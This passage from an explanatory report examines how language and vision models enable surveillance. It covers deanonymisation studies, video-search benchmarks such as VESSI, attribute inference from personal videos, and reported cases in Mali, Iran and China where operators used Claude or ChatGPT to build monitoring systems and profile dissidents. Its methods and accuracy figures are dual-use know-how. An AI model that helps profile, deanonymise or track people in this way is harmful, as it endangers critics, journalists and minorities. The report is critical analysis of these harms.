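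so each tenfold increase in the pool costs about nine percentage points. Extending the line to a million candidates gives about 45%. That is more than ten times the largest pool they tested, so it is only a rough guide.

### Easier to find than most people

The main weakness of these results is the choice of people. Lermen and colleagues needed users whose identity they could confirm in order to check whether a match was right, so the Hacker News users in both experiments were people who had published a link to their own LinkedIn page. Such people have little reason to be careful about mentioning an employer or a home town, and removing the direct identifiers afterwards doesn't make their posts resemble those of someone who was hiding. The split Reddit accounts have a similar problem, because two halves of one account resemble each other more than a person's public account resembles a secret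 one.

Lermen and colleagues acknowledge this and say their results may overstate recall for real pseudonymous users. They expect the rate of wrong guesses to carry over better, since a well-calibrated system should give no answer when it has little evidence. The models may also have seen some of the posts in training, which would make the test less reliable, but an attacker would have the same advantage.

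A later study suggests that results depend on which people are chosen. Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, wrote 822 artificial interviews based on real people who had introduced themselves on Reddit and linked to pages about their lives. The best models, two of them open-weight, named the right person in 47% to 48% of the interviews. Some open-weight models named 15% to 28% without searching the web, using what they had learned in training. Wen and Li also tried to identify the people in 1,250 real interviews that Anthropic had published with names removed. They found 43 possible matches (3.4%), which they couldn't confirm without an answer key. They used a smaller model on the real interviews, which probably explains some of the difference, but I expect most of it arises because few people have a public page describing their life.

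Language models can identify some writers with a large published record from short passages. Semafor's *AI tools are making online anonymity increasingly difficult* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 named the journalist Kelsey Piper as the author of unpublished passages of 150 words. In The Argument's *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*, Piper says it also recognised her from things she wrote at school. The model could not identify people who had published nothing under their real names.

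### When most accounts have no match

Every person in the LinkedIn test had an account in the pool. If an agency tried to put names to 10,000 critical accounts, many of the authors might not appear in its records. The share who do appear is the base rate, and it affects how far the agency can trust a link.

If all 10,000 accounts have a match, a method with 45.1% recall makes 4,510 correct links. At 99% precision, it also makes about 46 wrong ones (4,510/0.99 − 4,510). If only 1% of the accounts, or 100, have a match, the same method finds about 45 of them. If it still makes 46 wrong links, about half of all its links are wrong.

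| | All accounts have a match | 1% have a match |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts with a match | 10,000 | 100 |
| Right links | 4,510 | 45 |
| Wrong links (assumed constant) | 46 | 46 |
| Share of links that are right | 99% | 49% |

The constant 46 is an assumption, and probably a generous one. When the right person is in the pool, they compete with the lookalikes for the method's choice. When they are missing, a lookalike has a better chance of winning. Lermen and colleagues allow for this by using separate error rates. Let π be the share of accounts with a match, R the recall, E₁ the rate of wrong links among accounts with a match, and E₂ the rate among accounts without one. Then

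precision = πR / (πR + πE₁ + (1 − π)E₂)

When π is small, nearly everything depends on E₂. In the example both error rates are 0.46%.

The agency can respond by raising the threshold. Lermen and colleagues estimate from their test on old and new comments that a simpler version of their method could still find about 9% of matchable users at 90% precision, even if only one account in 10,000 had a match. Among ten million accounts, 1,000 would have a match, and the method would make about 90 correct links and 10 wrong ones.

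This estimate is less reliable than the others because E₂ was measured on only 5,000 accounts without a match. With matches this rare, a single wrong link among those accounts would have pushed the precision far below 90%, so the estimate seems to assume that there were none. But finding no errors in a sample of that size is compatible with a true rate as high as about 3 in 5,000. Among ten million accounts, that rate would produce about 6,000 wrong links alongside the 90 right ones.

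A list of 91 links, 45 of them correct, may be good enough for an investigator who has time to check each one by hand, but if the agency acts on the list without checking it, the 46 people linked by mistake have to explain posts they didn't write.

### Chilling effects

People may censor themselves when they think somebody could be reading what they write. This is called a chilling effect, and language models could strengthen it by making it cheaper to read large numbers of posts. Suppose posting a criticism is worth $50 to its author, and the fine if an official reads it is $5,000. If analysts read one post in a thousand, the expected fine is $5, so the author posts. A model that reads every post raises the expected fine to $5,000, and the author keeps quiet.

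*Strategic Analysis of Dissent and Self-Censorship* (2025) presents a fuller model that includes how much dissent the authorities tolerate. In this model, when surveillance is perfect, whether people defy the authorities depends only on their boldness, not on how much they want to dissent. The model predicts more self-censorship in Russia than in China, other things being equal, because Russia's newer monitoring system captures more of what people do online. Nobody has confirmed this prediction yet.

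The best-known evidence comes from June 2013, when Edward Snowden's leaks revealed that the US National Security Agency was monitoring the internet. Penney's *Chilling Effects* found that traffic to Wikipedia articles on sensitive topics fell immediately. Citizen Lab, the research group where Penney was a fellow, puts the fall at nearly 30% for articles about terrorist groups and their methods in its summary, *Chilling Effects* (2016). Traffic fell further for topics that survey respondents had called especially sensitive. According to Techdirt's *The Chilling Effect Of Mass Surveillance Quantified*, the fall is 20% without the outlying figures for Hamas.

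Interest in terrorism rises and falls with the news, so some of the drop may have had other causes. The larger fall for the most sensitive topics is harder to explain that way. The Intercept (2016) describes a study which found that, after the leaks, people also made fewer Google searches that they thought might get them into trouble with the government. It also mentions a survey by the writers' organisation PEN America, in which one in six writers had held back from writing something.

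All of this evidence predates modern language models, and no study here measures how people react to AI reading their posts. But Wikipedia's readers changed their habits only when they heard about the monitoring, which had begun before June 2013. A government could therefore silence people with a system that links half its accounts to the wrong person, as long as the public believes it works. The effect would be hard to measure because nobody can count the posts that people decided not to write.

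## How do vision models automate the watching of images and video?

A shop with ten security cameras records 240 hours of video a day. Staff usually look at the footage only after something has gone wrong, so most of what the cameras record about people is never seen. A vision model can look at every frame and answer a question about it.

### From fixed detectors to typed questions

Software has analysed video for many years, but each system did one job. In *Trends in AI Research for the Visual Surveillance of Populations*, Acharya, Langenkamp and Dunham (2022) list six of these jobs: recognising faces, spotting the same person on another camera, recognising actions such as running, classifying emotions, counting crowds, and detecting attempts to fool a face recognition system. Only 2% of the surveillance papers they found dealt with more than one of these jobs.

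A vision-language model takes typed requests, so a security team can ask it to find a man with a ladder, then narrow the request to a man with a ladder near the back door. In *Evaluating CLIP*, Agarwal, Krueger and colleagues (2021) expected people to refine their requests this way. They give the example of a user who sorts animal pictures into dogs, cats and fish, sees that it works, and adds "shark" and "haddock".

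Recognising faces is a separate problem. A dedicated face recognition system learns from many photographs of the same people to turn each face into a vector, so that vectors from two pictures of one person are close together. It can then compare a new face with a database of known ones. General-purpose models learn mostly from pictures paired with text, which makes them better at describing a person than at telling two similar people apart. A description is enough for many purposes, such as a landlord checking whether the man in the red coat stayed overnight, which doesn't require the man's name.

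### CLIP's surveillance tests

In 2021, Radford and colleagues tested CLIP on footage from surveillance cameras. They wrote captions for 515 low-resolution images from 12 video sequences and had CLIP choose the right caption for each from at least six. It identified the main subject, such as an empty car park or a school campus, 91.8% of the time. They then added a caption that was nearly right, such as one that gave the wrong colour for a parked car. Accuracy fell to 51.1%, and CLIP chose the nearly right caption 40.7% of the time. At detecting whether a small detail was present, such as a person standing in the corner, it did about as well as guessing.

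CLIP could therefore sort footage by place, but it was poorly suited to security monitoring, which usually requires spotting a person in the corner of the frame.

The same researchers had CLIP name the celebrities in about 8,000 photographs. It chose correctly 59.2% of the time from a list of 100 names, 43.3% from 1,000 and 42.2% from 2,000. Random guessing would be right 1% of the time on the shortest list and 0.05% on the longest. Google's celebrity recognition service did better, but CLIP had learned the faces from captioned pictures on the internet, without being trained specifically for the task. Radford and colleagues expected more powerful models to need fewer pictures of each person, and so to recognize people who are only slightly famous.

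### How well do newer models match faces?

Bhat and Jain (2023), in *Face Recognition in the age of CLIP & Billion image datasets*, tested whether CLIP models could match faces without using names. For each of 202,599 celebrity photographs, they checked whether the most similar other photograph showed the same person. The best CLIP model succeeded 80.95% of the time, compared with 87.61% for a free face recognition package. They also searched a public index of web images with 1,000 of the photographs, and 728 searches returned at least three likely matches, though they judged matches by the similarity of the vectors and did not check who was in the pictures. An image search engine built on CLIP can therefore also be used to search for faces, even if its makers did not intend that.

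Vision-language models that answer in words do worse than dedicated systems at recognizing faces. Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel (2025), in *Benchmarking Multimodal Large Language Models for Face Recognition*, showed 27 open models pairs of photographs and asked whether both showed the same person. Half the pairs did, so guessing would score 50%, and nine of the models scored within half a percentage point of that. The best model, Qwen2-VL-7B, averaged 81.1%, while the best dedicated system averaged 97.3%, so the general-purpose model made about seven times as many mistakes. Its weakness was clearest when the photographs were taken decades apart, where it scored 66.0%, compared with 98.3% for a dedicated system.

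Newer and larger models were not reliably better. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the successor to the best model, averaged 76.6%, and a version with 32 billion parameters averaged only 70.3%. Extra training on faces raised another model's average by about two points. Licence restrictions on the photographs kept commercial models out of the comparison, so it doesn't cover the strongest systems. It also tested a different skill from CLIP's celebrity test, since matching two photographs requires no knowledge of who is in them.

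A dedicated face recognition system is still the obvious choice for an agency that already has a database of faces. The agency could also combine the two kinds of software, using a general-purpose model to find the moment when someone climbs a fence and face recognition to identify the climber.

### Searching crime footage with VESSI

The most detailed recent test of this kind of searching is *VESSI* (Cavasin, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2026). The researchers, two of whom work for the Italian security company CY4GATE, designed a system to help police find the relevant parts of long recordings. They tested it on 950 videos, about 34 hours in total, covering 13 kinds of incident, including robbery, arson, shoplifting and road accidents.

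The software takes one frame from each second of video and gives it to a vision-language model with a yes-or-no question, such as "Do you see an act of fighting in the frame?" Two other versions of the question use broader or less direct wording. If the model's output is anything other than yes or no, the software records it as unclear and raises no alert.

The software also gives each answer a confidence score,

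ζ = (1/T) Σᵢ maxⱼ pᵢ(j)

where *T* is the number of tokens in the answer and pᵢ(j) is the probability that the model assigned to token *j* at step *i*. The highest-scoring frames go to a human reviewer, along with the time at which each appeared. A score of 0.9 means that the model strongly favoured the word "yes", not that there is a 90% chance of a crime. The results below count every yes, whatever its confidence.

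Cavasin and colleagues compared four open-weight models, each with about 7 billion parameters and small enough to run on a single high-end gaming graphics card. To measure errors, they hand-labelled 5,909 frames from 65 of the crime videos. They also ran all 13 sets of questions on 50 ordinary videos with no crime.

| Model | Crime videos with at least one "yes" | Time saved | Frames showing the crime that it flagged | Other frames in crime videos that it flagged | Frames in ordinary videos that it flagged |
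|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 66.9% | 85.3% | 25% | 6.4% | 0.07% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 74.1% | 64.6% | 41% | 17.8% | 1.4% |
| DeepSeek-VL | 95.6% | 74.1% | 78% | 55.0% | 17.1% |
| InstructBLIP | 99.1% | 91.0% | 95% | 82.0% | 41.9% |

InstructBLIP missed very little because it flagged nearly everything. In the shoplifting videos, it flagged 97% of frames on average. Qwen2.5-VL was the most selective, and Cavasin and colleagues rated it the best of the four models.

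The 85% saving in review time compares the length of the videos with the time the computer needed to process them. No human reviewer took part. Qwen2.5-VL takes about 0.145 seconds per frame and processes one frame for each second of video, so it finishes in about 15% of the playing time. The human reviewer's work comes afterwards and depends on how many frames the model flags.

The 66.9% also needs careful interpretation, because a video counts as flagged if the model answers yes for any frame, including one that doesn't show the crime. The question also always named the kind of crime that the video was known to contain. An officer with an unlabelled recording would have to ask about all 13 kinds. Asking about them one at a time would take the computer 1.9 seconds per frame, which is too slow to keep up with even one live camera, although it could keep up with six if it had only one question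 to answer.

Cavasin and colleagues ranked the models with a combined score,

score = C + T − 0.5D − H

where *C* is the share of videos with at least one yes, *T* the time saved, *D* the share of frames flagged, and *H* a penalty for flagging too many frames of the same video. *H* can be as low as −0.5, for a model that always flags fewer than 10%. Qwen2.5-VL scored 1.60 and LLaVA-1.5 scored 1.19. But a model that ran as fast as Qwen2.5-VL and always answered no would score 0 + 0.85 − 0 + 0.5 = 1.35, which would put a useless system in second place.

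A simpler comparison gives better evidence that Qwen2.5-VL can tell crime from ordinary life. The model flagged the crime it was asked about at least once in 66.9% of the crime videos, and falsely flagged a crime at least once in only 1.5% of its passes through the ordinary videos. It flagged 87% of the fighting and robbery videos but only 23% of the shooting videos.

The difficulty arises partly because the system assesses each frame separately. A still of a woman holding a bottle in a shop looks the same whether or not she later pays for it. Other researchers have tried to keep the order of events. LAVAD writes a caption for each frame and has a language model read the captions together. CPVAD first divides the video into scenes, which cut the number of questions to the model from 146,449 to 5,340 on one collection of videos.

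The four models in the test date from early 2025 or earlier and are far smaller than the strongest current models. The results therefore show what someone could do cheaply on one workstation, without sending the footage to any AI company.

### False alarms from a single camera

A camera that supplies one frame per second produces 86,400 frames a day. If the model wrongly flags a share *f* of them, the number of false alerts is

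false alerts per day = 86,400 × f

A model that checks one frame per second and wrongly flags 1% of frames would raise 864 false alerts per camera per day. A railway station with 200 cameras would get 172,800 a day.

In the VESSI test, Qwen2.5-VL had a false-alert rate of 0.07% on ordinary video. At that rate, it would raise about 60 false alerts a day for each question, or nearly 800 if the operator asked about all 13 crimes. Its rate on the crime-free frames of crime videos was 6.4%, which would mean about 5,500 false alerts a day for one question. Those frames probably contain more running, crowding and broken glass than a normal day does, so the lower rate is likely to be closer for a quiet corridor and the higher one for a busy street at night. InstructBLIP would raise about 36,000 false alerts a day at its rate on ordinary video.

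Real incidents are rare, so each alert is less likely to be right. Suppose a camera records one minute-long fight a day and the model checks one frame per second. Qwen2.5-VL flags a quarter of the frames that show a crime, so it would produce about 15 correct alerts. If it also wrongly flagged 1% of the other frames, it would produce 863 false alerts, and only 1.7% of all alerts would be right. If it wrongly flagged 0.07%, it would produce 60 false alerts, and 20% would be right. About 72% of its alerts were right on the hand-labelled frames, but 40% of the frames in that set showed a crime.

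An operator can reduce the number of alerts by requiring several in a row. In practice, though, errors are not independent from one frame to the next. A coat on a hook that looks like a person hiding will look like one in the next frame too, and may set off the alarm all night, whereas independent errors at a 1% rate would produce three consecutive false alerts about once every 12 days. Grouping consecutive alerts at least lets the operator dismiss them together.

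False alarms also do less to prevent mass surveillance than one might expect from these numbers. If 1,000 cameras each raise 60 false alerts a day and a reviewer needs ten seconds to dismiss each one, the reviewing takes 167 hours a day, or 21 people on eight-hour shifts. Watching all the footage would take 3,000 people. Checking every alert is therefore practical for an agency willing to miss some incidents. The public is in more danger when the agency doesn't check them, because a guard may then be sent after someone who has done nothing wrong.

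### What a personal video gives away

People also publish a lot of footage of themselves. A vision-language model can infer personal attributes from it, as language models do from Reddit posts, and can often estimate where a picture was taken. *Where on Earth?* (2025) introduces a test of this skill and lists road markings, sign styles and local vegetation among the clues. It names stalking, harassment and illicit tracking as possible misuses. Image files may also contain GPS coordinates, which many phones attach to photographs, but the test uses images without such data so that models have to rely on the picture.

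Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Pervasive Blind Spot*, collected 508 everyday videos that 58 people in China had published online. Seven models and 60 volunteers tried to work out seven facts about each video's creator, including income, occupation and place of residence. The researchers conclude that the models have "superhuman" abilities, and some of the models' scores are far above the volunteers'. They report that one model identified occupation correctly 76.9% of the time, compared with 29.9% for people.

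That model, GPT-4o mini, declined to answer for 96.5% of the videos. The volunteers could also answer "unknown", but they almost never did, except about location. The 76.9% is also missing from the paper's table of results, where the best score for occupation is 68.3%. A fairer comparison is the share of all videos that the models and the volunteers each got right, which is accuracy multiplied by the share of videos answered. For each fact, the table uses the best of the 13 combinations of model and input, which slightly favours the models.

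| Fact about the creator | People, right out of all videos | Best model, right out of all videos | That model's accuracy when it answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place of residence | 21% | 28% | 37% |
| Education | 38% | 41% | 57% |
| Income | 23% | 25% | 26% |
| Occupation | 30% | 32% | 35% |
| Gender | 67% | 62% | 79% |
| Age | 56% | 48% | 73% |
| Marital status | 48% | 25% | 56% |

On this measure the models were roughly as good as the volunteers, and clearly better only on place of residence. This is still worrying, because a model can process thousands of videos overnight, far more than a person could watch. A stalker or fraudster may also prefer a system that gives no answer when it has little evidence. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may well do better.

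Some of the reasoning behind the guesses was weak. One model inferred that a creator was female partly because of slow, low-angle shots of stone railings and reflections in water, and that she was single because no companion appeared. When Zhang and colleagues hid objects the models had cited as evidence, the effect often did not match the importance the models had given those objects. Mobile phones, which appear in all sorts of videos, tended to mislead the models. Someone who relied on a model's explanation to decide what to blur could easily blur the wrong thing.

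Users have noticed these abilities. In interviews with 17 people in China for *Through Their Eyes* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), nine described a model working out a location from their pictures. One said it had named their street from a photograph of a pigeon. Another said it got the province right but the city wrong. These accounts are recollections rather than measurements, and hidden GPS data could explain some of the more startling ones.

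### How much vision research feeds surveillance?

Some researchers argue that surveillance is a main product of computer vision, not an occasional misuse of it. In *Computer-vision research powers surveillance technology*, published in *Nature* in 2025, Pratyusha Ria Kalluri, Abeba Birhane and colleagues studied more than 19,000 papers from 1990 to 2020 from a leading computer-vision conference, and more than 23,000 patents that cited them. The number of papers linked to surveillance patents rose fivefold between the 1990s and the 2010s, according to Scimex's *Big Brother IS watching you!* In a random sample of 100 papers and patents that the researchers read closely, 90% of the papers and 86% of the patents extracted data about humans.

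Trinity College Dublin, where Birhane works, lists Microsoft, Carnegie Mellon University and MIT as the institutions that contributed most. It quotes her as saying the team found "pervasive and normalised surveillance", contrary to a general belief that only a small part of the field is harmful.

The 90% figure depends on a broad definition. Extracting data about humans includes detecting a pedestrian so that a car can brake, and the study also looked at the analysis of homes, streets and offices. These techniques can all support surveillance, but many of the papers had other aims. A patent's citation of a paper is weak evidence that anyone built the product or that the paper was essential to it. The fivefold rise in the number of papers exaggerates any change in what researchers chose to work on, because the conference also grew over those decades. The sample of 100 adds only modest uncertainty,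 since chance would normally shift a figure of 90% by only about six points.

The researchers also found that papers often use the word "object" for a person. In 404 Media's *How the Surveillance AI Pipeline Literally Objectifies Human Beings*, Myra Cheng, one of the team, argues that this makes it easier to ignore what a method may do to people. The term also has an innocent explanation, since the same detector often finds people, dogs and bicycles. Searching the papers for words like "surveillance" would still miss many relevant ones, so the team read its sample by hand.

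Acharya and colleagues reached a very different figure, classing 5.5% of roughly 260,000 computer-vision papers published between 2015 and 2019 as surveillance research. They counted only papers that mentioned one of their six tasks, left out vehicle tracking and general methods such as object detection, and called the result conservative. About half of the 2019 papers mentioned such general methods.

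The lower figure, about one paper in twenty, covers research on tasks closely tied to watching people, while the much higher figure covers research on techniques that could be used for it. The higher figure is more relevant to general-purpose models, because a better method for recognising objects improves both wildlife cameras and border cameras. Both studies end before CLIP's release in 2021.

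## Who already uses these models for surveillance?

People linked to the governments of China, Iran and Mali have used general-purpose models for surveillance, and American police and immigration officers use them too. The evidence for the foreign cases comes mostly from Anthropic, which shut down a series of operations between January and July 2026. The evidence for the American cases comes from official documents and news reports. Intelligence agencies in democracies publish little about their tools, so almost nothing is known about their use of these models.

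### Building the systems

The largest known case is Lakana 360, a phone-monitoring system in Mali. One Claude subscriber, probably an independent consultant in the capital, Bamako, built it for the state intelligence service. It covers about 25 million SIM cards on all three national mobile networks and collects call records, text messages and voice calls. An official can enter a phone number and get a dossier, written by a language model, on the person who uses that number.

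Malian law requires a court order for some of these records. According to Anthropic, the consultant designed the system to get around that requirement, and the part that writes dossiers doesn't require a warrant.

Claude helped write the software but did not read anyone's messages. Other models produce the dossiers on the intelligence service's own machines. When Anthropic banned the consultant, he lost Claude's help with programming, but the system kept running.

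Anthropic does not say whom the service has used Lakana 360 against, but Mali's government jails its critics. The Committee to Protect Journalists' *In Mali, 2 more journalists arrested under cybercrime law for criticizing authorities* (2026) describes two arrests that June, within days of both men appearing on the same television show. Finding them did not require phone records, and a system like Lakana 360 would be more useful for finding the people who talk to journalists in private.

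In Iran, two linked units used 16 Claude accounts. One, based in Qom, built tools for collecting the identities of social-media users, including a browser extension disguised as a religious utility. The other built a web interface for "Arman", a central case-management system that both units supplied with data. A person's file in Arman lists their beliefs, criminal record and social-media accounts, and has a tab marked "action".

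The second unit claimed to have profiled 6,388 Iranians in one year, or about 17 a day. It is unclear how many of those profiles involved AI. Arman's underlying code already existed when the unit asked Claude for an interface, so Claude made the system easier to use. Another Iranian user had Claude design parts of a system that combines number-plate recognition with mobile phone tracking.

### Analysing people

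The unit that built the Arman interface also analyzed 155,216 tweets and named 39 accounts belonging to the Iranian opposition and diaspora. Reading all the tweets at ten seconds each would take a person about 430 hours. However, ordinary software could do network analysis, such as counting who replies to whom, long before language models existed. Claude probably contributed mainly by writing the code and judging which posts expressed opposition.

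A Chinese operation used Claude to compile files on religious figures, including Catholic cardinals in Asia, leaders of the Presbyterian Church in Taiwan, Tibetan Buddhists and members of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China. Some targets were private citizens. Each file followed a template with a section for possible leverage over the person.

Anthropic says in its summary of trends that this work once took many teams of analysts and that a single office now produces thousands of investigations a month. The case study describes only one operator doing the work of a team, and it doesn't give the earlier staffing or repeat the monthly figure. If one person did produce 2,000 investigations a month, that would be about 90 per working day, or one every five minutes, which is too fast for almost anyone to check them properly.

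In the clearest example of a model supplying a missing skill, an operator who spoke no Arabic used Claude to monitor Uyghurs in Syria. Uyghurs are a mostly Muslim people from Xinjiang, in western China, and some had joined the new Syrian army. Claude sorted messages from more than 100 WhatsApp groups, profiled people who might be open to pressure, and translated live conversations in which the operator tried to recruit informants. It declined some of the most serious requests. The operator also looked for people with relatives still in Xinjiang. Pressuring people through those relatives only works with help from the Chinese authorities.

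### Drafting the paperwork

Much of the Chinese activity was office work. A city's cyber police unit used Claude to query a government surveillance database and write daily reports on politically sensitive incidents. A local state security bureau used it to draft daily briefings on dissidents and human-rights groups abroad, then wrote an internal manual so colleagues could do the same. The bureau also asked Claude about the route of a pro-democracy march in Vancouver and the venues of Uyghur cultural events in Turkey.

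A third user asked for a weekly report on "stability maintenance", the Chinese state's term for suppressing unrest. The report named ten private citizens for "control", which could mean close monitoring, coercive questioning or stopping them from filing a complaint with the government. Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* attributes this to the Chinese government, but Anthropic describes the user as a police academy student in one place and a police academic in another. If the report was coursework, the police may never have contacted the ten people.

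Another Chinese operation used Claude to score news articles by political sensitivity and turn them into briefings for officials. It handled between 15 and somewhat over 30 foreign articles a day, which one person could read in a morning. The model mainly saved the operator the work of translating the articles, summarising them and rewriting them in approved wording, such as "Taiwan authorities" instead of "Taiwan government".

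### Companies that sell surveillance

Governments can also buy surveillance from private firms. In June 2026 Anthropic banned an account that was building a commercial platform to profile social-media users in Iran and the Persian Gulf. Anthropic linked the account to S2T Unlocking Cyberspace, which appears to be an Israeli-Singaporean company.

The user gave Claude about 25 posts at a time and asked for each author's location, political leaning and demographic group, with a confidence rating for each answer. Researchers had tested similar attribute inference on Reddit comments. The platform sorted people into six groups (urban, clerical, military, youth, diaspora and rural) and produced briefings in formal Arabic that looked like government reports. The user was also preparing more than 255 fake accounts. Anthropic caught the platform at the pilot stage and found no sign that anyone had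 used fake accounts or hacking against real targets.

The journalism network Forbidden Stories described a similar S2T product in 2023, based on a brochure in leaked Colombian military files, so the company was selling this kind of service before Claude was good enough to help much. A vendor can build such a platform once and sell it to many governments, including those without the engineers to build their own.

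OpenAI's *Operation “Peer Review”* (2025) describes an earlier case in which a group of users, probably in China, used ChatGPT to write sales pitches for a social-media monitoring tool and debug code for it. This was the first such effort OpenAI had caught, according to Engadget's *OpenAI bans Chinese accounts using ChatGPT to edit code*.

The pitches described a tool that would find online discussion of Chinese politics, especially calls to join human-rights demonstrations, and report it to the Chinese authorities. The users also asked ChatGPT to proofread claims that their findings had reached Chinese embassies, as well as agents watching protests in the United States, Germany and Britain. OpenAI could not verify any of this, and a sales pitch is weak evidence of what a product does. OpenAI saw people building and advertising the tool but never saw it working. Llama 3.1 8B, the laptop-sized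 open-weight model from the persuasion experiments, appeared most often in the code as the model that would run the tool.

### How certain are the attributions?

Nearly all of these attributions come from the developers. Some operators revealed who they were, including a user in the religious-affairs case who told Claude that they were an information security officer for the Chinese state. Most news coverage, such as Al-Monitor's *China, Iran among countries that have used AI to aid spying* (2026), repeats Anthropic's findings without independent confirmation. The S2T case has the best outside support, although the leaked brochure shows only that the company sold similar products, not that it held the account.

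| Operation | Who the developer thinks ran it | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Two Iranian units | Groups tied to paramilitary and domestic security agencies | High |
| Chinese briefings on foreign news | A contractor with government clients, not a state body | Medium |
| Recruitment of informants in Syria | A contractor for Chinese state security, not a state body | Low |
| Lakana 360 | A consultant working with Mali's intelligence service | None given |
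| Files on religious figures | An operation aligned with the Chinese government | None given |
| "Stability maintenance" reports | A police unit, a police academy student and a security bureau | None given |
| Profiling in Iran and the Gulf | S2T, or someone acting for it | None given |
| Peer Review | People probably based in China | None given |

The medium and low ratings concern whether the operator was a contractor or an official. Anthropic expresses less doubt that the work served the Chinese state.

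### Police cameras in the United States

Flock Safety sells cameras to police in more than 6,000 American communities. The company is best known for number-plate readers, but some of its cameras also let officers search for people by typing a description. 404 Media's *How Cops Use Flock to Track People, Not Cars* reports that police did this at least hundreds of times, with requests such as "person on skateboard". Some searches covered many hundreds of cameras, and some specified a person's race or signs of their political affiliation.

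Flock says that its plate readers do not recognise faces, but a search for a particular tattoo or sports shirt doesn't need one.

The argument for these tools is mainly that they save time. Bloomberg Law's *Controversial Surveillance Startup Flock Adds AI to Police Tech* (2025) reports Flock's claim that its AI search would bring up a few dozen relevant images in a few seconds. BGR's *Flock Cameras Are Tracking More Than License Plates* notes that the company also promotes typed searches as a way to find suspects and missing people. The argument is reasonable, since an officer who can search every nearby camera for a yellow coat is more likely to find a missing child wearing one than an officer who must watch the recordings in turn. But these claims come from the company that sells the product. Stronger evidence would compare how quickly police find missing people with and without the search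 tool.

Civil-liberties groups worry more about searches that do not begin with a crime. *Flock Camera Logs Reveal Police Loitering Searches* (Corvin, 2026) describes 1,200 logs in which police used loitering labels to retrieve footage of people in cars and on foot. Loitering is an offence in some American towns, so some of these searches may have had a legal basis, but it is far less serious than a child's disappearance.

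Flock is now testing OS Investigate, a tool that can connect vehicle sightings with arrest records, emergency calls and commercial identity databases. The Next Web's *Flock built an AI tool that lets police search for people* (2026) summarises an investigation by WIRED, whose reporters reconstructed the tool from files exposed through Flock's login pages. Of the ready-made prompts the reporters examined, 14 needed no number plate, name or physical description. For these, an officer enters a place, a period and a kind of behaviour, and the tool returns the people or vehicles that match.

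One prompt searches for vehicles that visited three or more shops in three days, presumably to catch organised shoplifters. If 1,000 vehicles match and five of them carry shoplifters, 99.5% of the vehicles on the list belong to people who were only shopping. A detective could still use the list by checking it against the dates of known thefts.

Chad Marlow, a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union, told WIRED that an officer who asks whether there are criminal patterns will get a different answer from one who tells the software to find them. The ACLU had already objected to Flock's older pattern searches, including one for vehicles often seen together. It argued that police could use them to generate suspicion as well as to follow it up.

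Flock did not dispute the features WIRED described. It said OS Investigate was still in development with a small group of police partners and might change before any wider release.

A second objection is that officers abuse the access they already have. The Next Web cites a Washington Post count of at least 50 law-enforcement officials who had faced accusations or charges over misuse of plate readers, 46 of them in cases involving Flock. Some had allegedly stalked former partners. Looking up a plate doesn't require a general-purpose model, so AI did not cause these abuses. But an officer who wants to follow someone could do more with a tool that also links a plate to relatives, phone numbers and online accounts.

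Flock introduced new controls in August 2026 in response to the scrutiny described in *Flock rolls out new police auditing and accountability controls following surveillance concerns* (Duffy, 2026). They include automatic lockouts for unusual activity and, by the end of the year, a requirement that officers attach a case code to each search. These controls suit searches that a person starts, but it is less clear which case code would apply to a list of suspects that software produced before anyone reported a crime.

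A Texas officer used Flock's network to search nationwide for a woman who had given herself an abortion. The ACLU treats this as surveillance of an illegal abortion, but the police report calls her a victim and gives the reason for the search as finding out which city she and her children might be in. 404 Media's *Texas Police Used AI to Write Report About Using Flock* found that officers had written parts of that report with Draft One, software that turns body-camera audio into a draft in about five minutes. The sheriff's office said that officers remain in full control. Courts and journalists depend on such reports to learn why police searched for somebody, so it matters whether an officer or a model first wrote the explanation.

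### Immigration enforcement

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) publishes a list of its AI systems, so its use of language models is easier to study than most. FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026) counted more than 200 active entries in January 2026, nearly 37% more than in July 2025. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which arrests and deports people, had added 25. Law enforcement was the department's leading use of AI, according to Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026), and the entries included analysis of social media.

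ICE uses a language model to process tips from the public. DHS's *AI-Enhanced ICE Tip Processing* says that sorting tips by hand took too long, so the model now adds a short summary to each one and helps staff find the urgent cases. People still handle the next step, at least as ICE has described it. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS revamps ICE tip line* quotes a notice saying that specialists search government databases and refer leads to other offices. Faster sorting lets them act on more tips, including any sent out of spite.

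The other system, ELITE, comes from the data company Palantir. DHS's *Enhanced Lead Identification and Targeting* describes a narrow use of AI, extracting addresses from messy documents such as warrants and criminal records. 404 Media's *‘ELITE’* describes a much broader product that fills a map with potential deportation targets, opens a dossier on each person, and gives a confidence score for their current address. ICE uses ELITE to find places where many people it might detain could be living. Tech Policy Press' *DHS AI Surveillance Arsenal Grows as Agency Defies Courts* says that some of the data comes from the Department of Health and Human Services.

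Both descriptions can be accurate, since the language model may be one small part of the product. The difference affects how much checking the system gets. Federal rules require extra safeguards for "high-impact" AI, a category that normally includes law enforcement, but an agency can decide that a particular system doesn't qualify. DHS did this for 46 of its active entries, including ELITE, which it said only produces tidy addresses and is not the main basis for any decision. That reasoning is weak, because the address determines which home officers go to, and if it is out of date, they go to the home of someone they weren't looking for.

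### Cheaper, but aimed at the same people?

Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told Axios that AI makes state surveillance cheaper and more efficient but does not fundamentally change whom governments target. Most of the foreign cases fit this pattern. China was monitoring Tibetans, Uyghurs and Falun Gong, and Iran its opposition, long before either had language models. One Iranian operation started with an existing list of Israeli and Jewish diaspora figures and used Claude to add details about them.

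But a fall in cost can change which individuals end up with a file, even when the groups of interest stay the same. If an agency has a budget *B* and each file costs *c*, the number of people it can investigate is

n = B / c

Suppose a bureau spends $100,000 a year on files that cost $1,000 each. It can investigate 100 people, and will probably choose the leaders of the movement it fears. In one of the Reddit profiling experiments, a model's work was estimated to cost about a fiftieth of a human's. At $20 a file, the same budget covers 5,000 people, so the bureau can also target a student who once went to a march, even if its priorities haven't changed.

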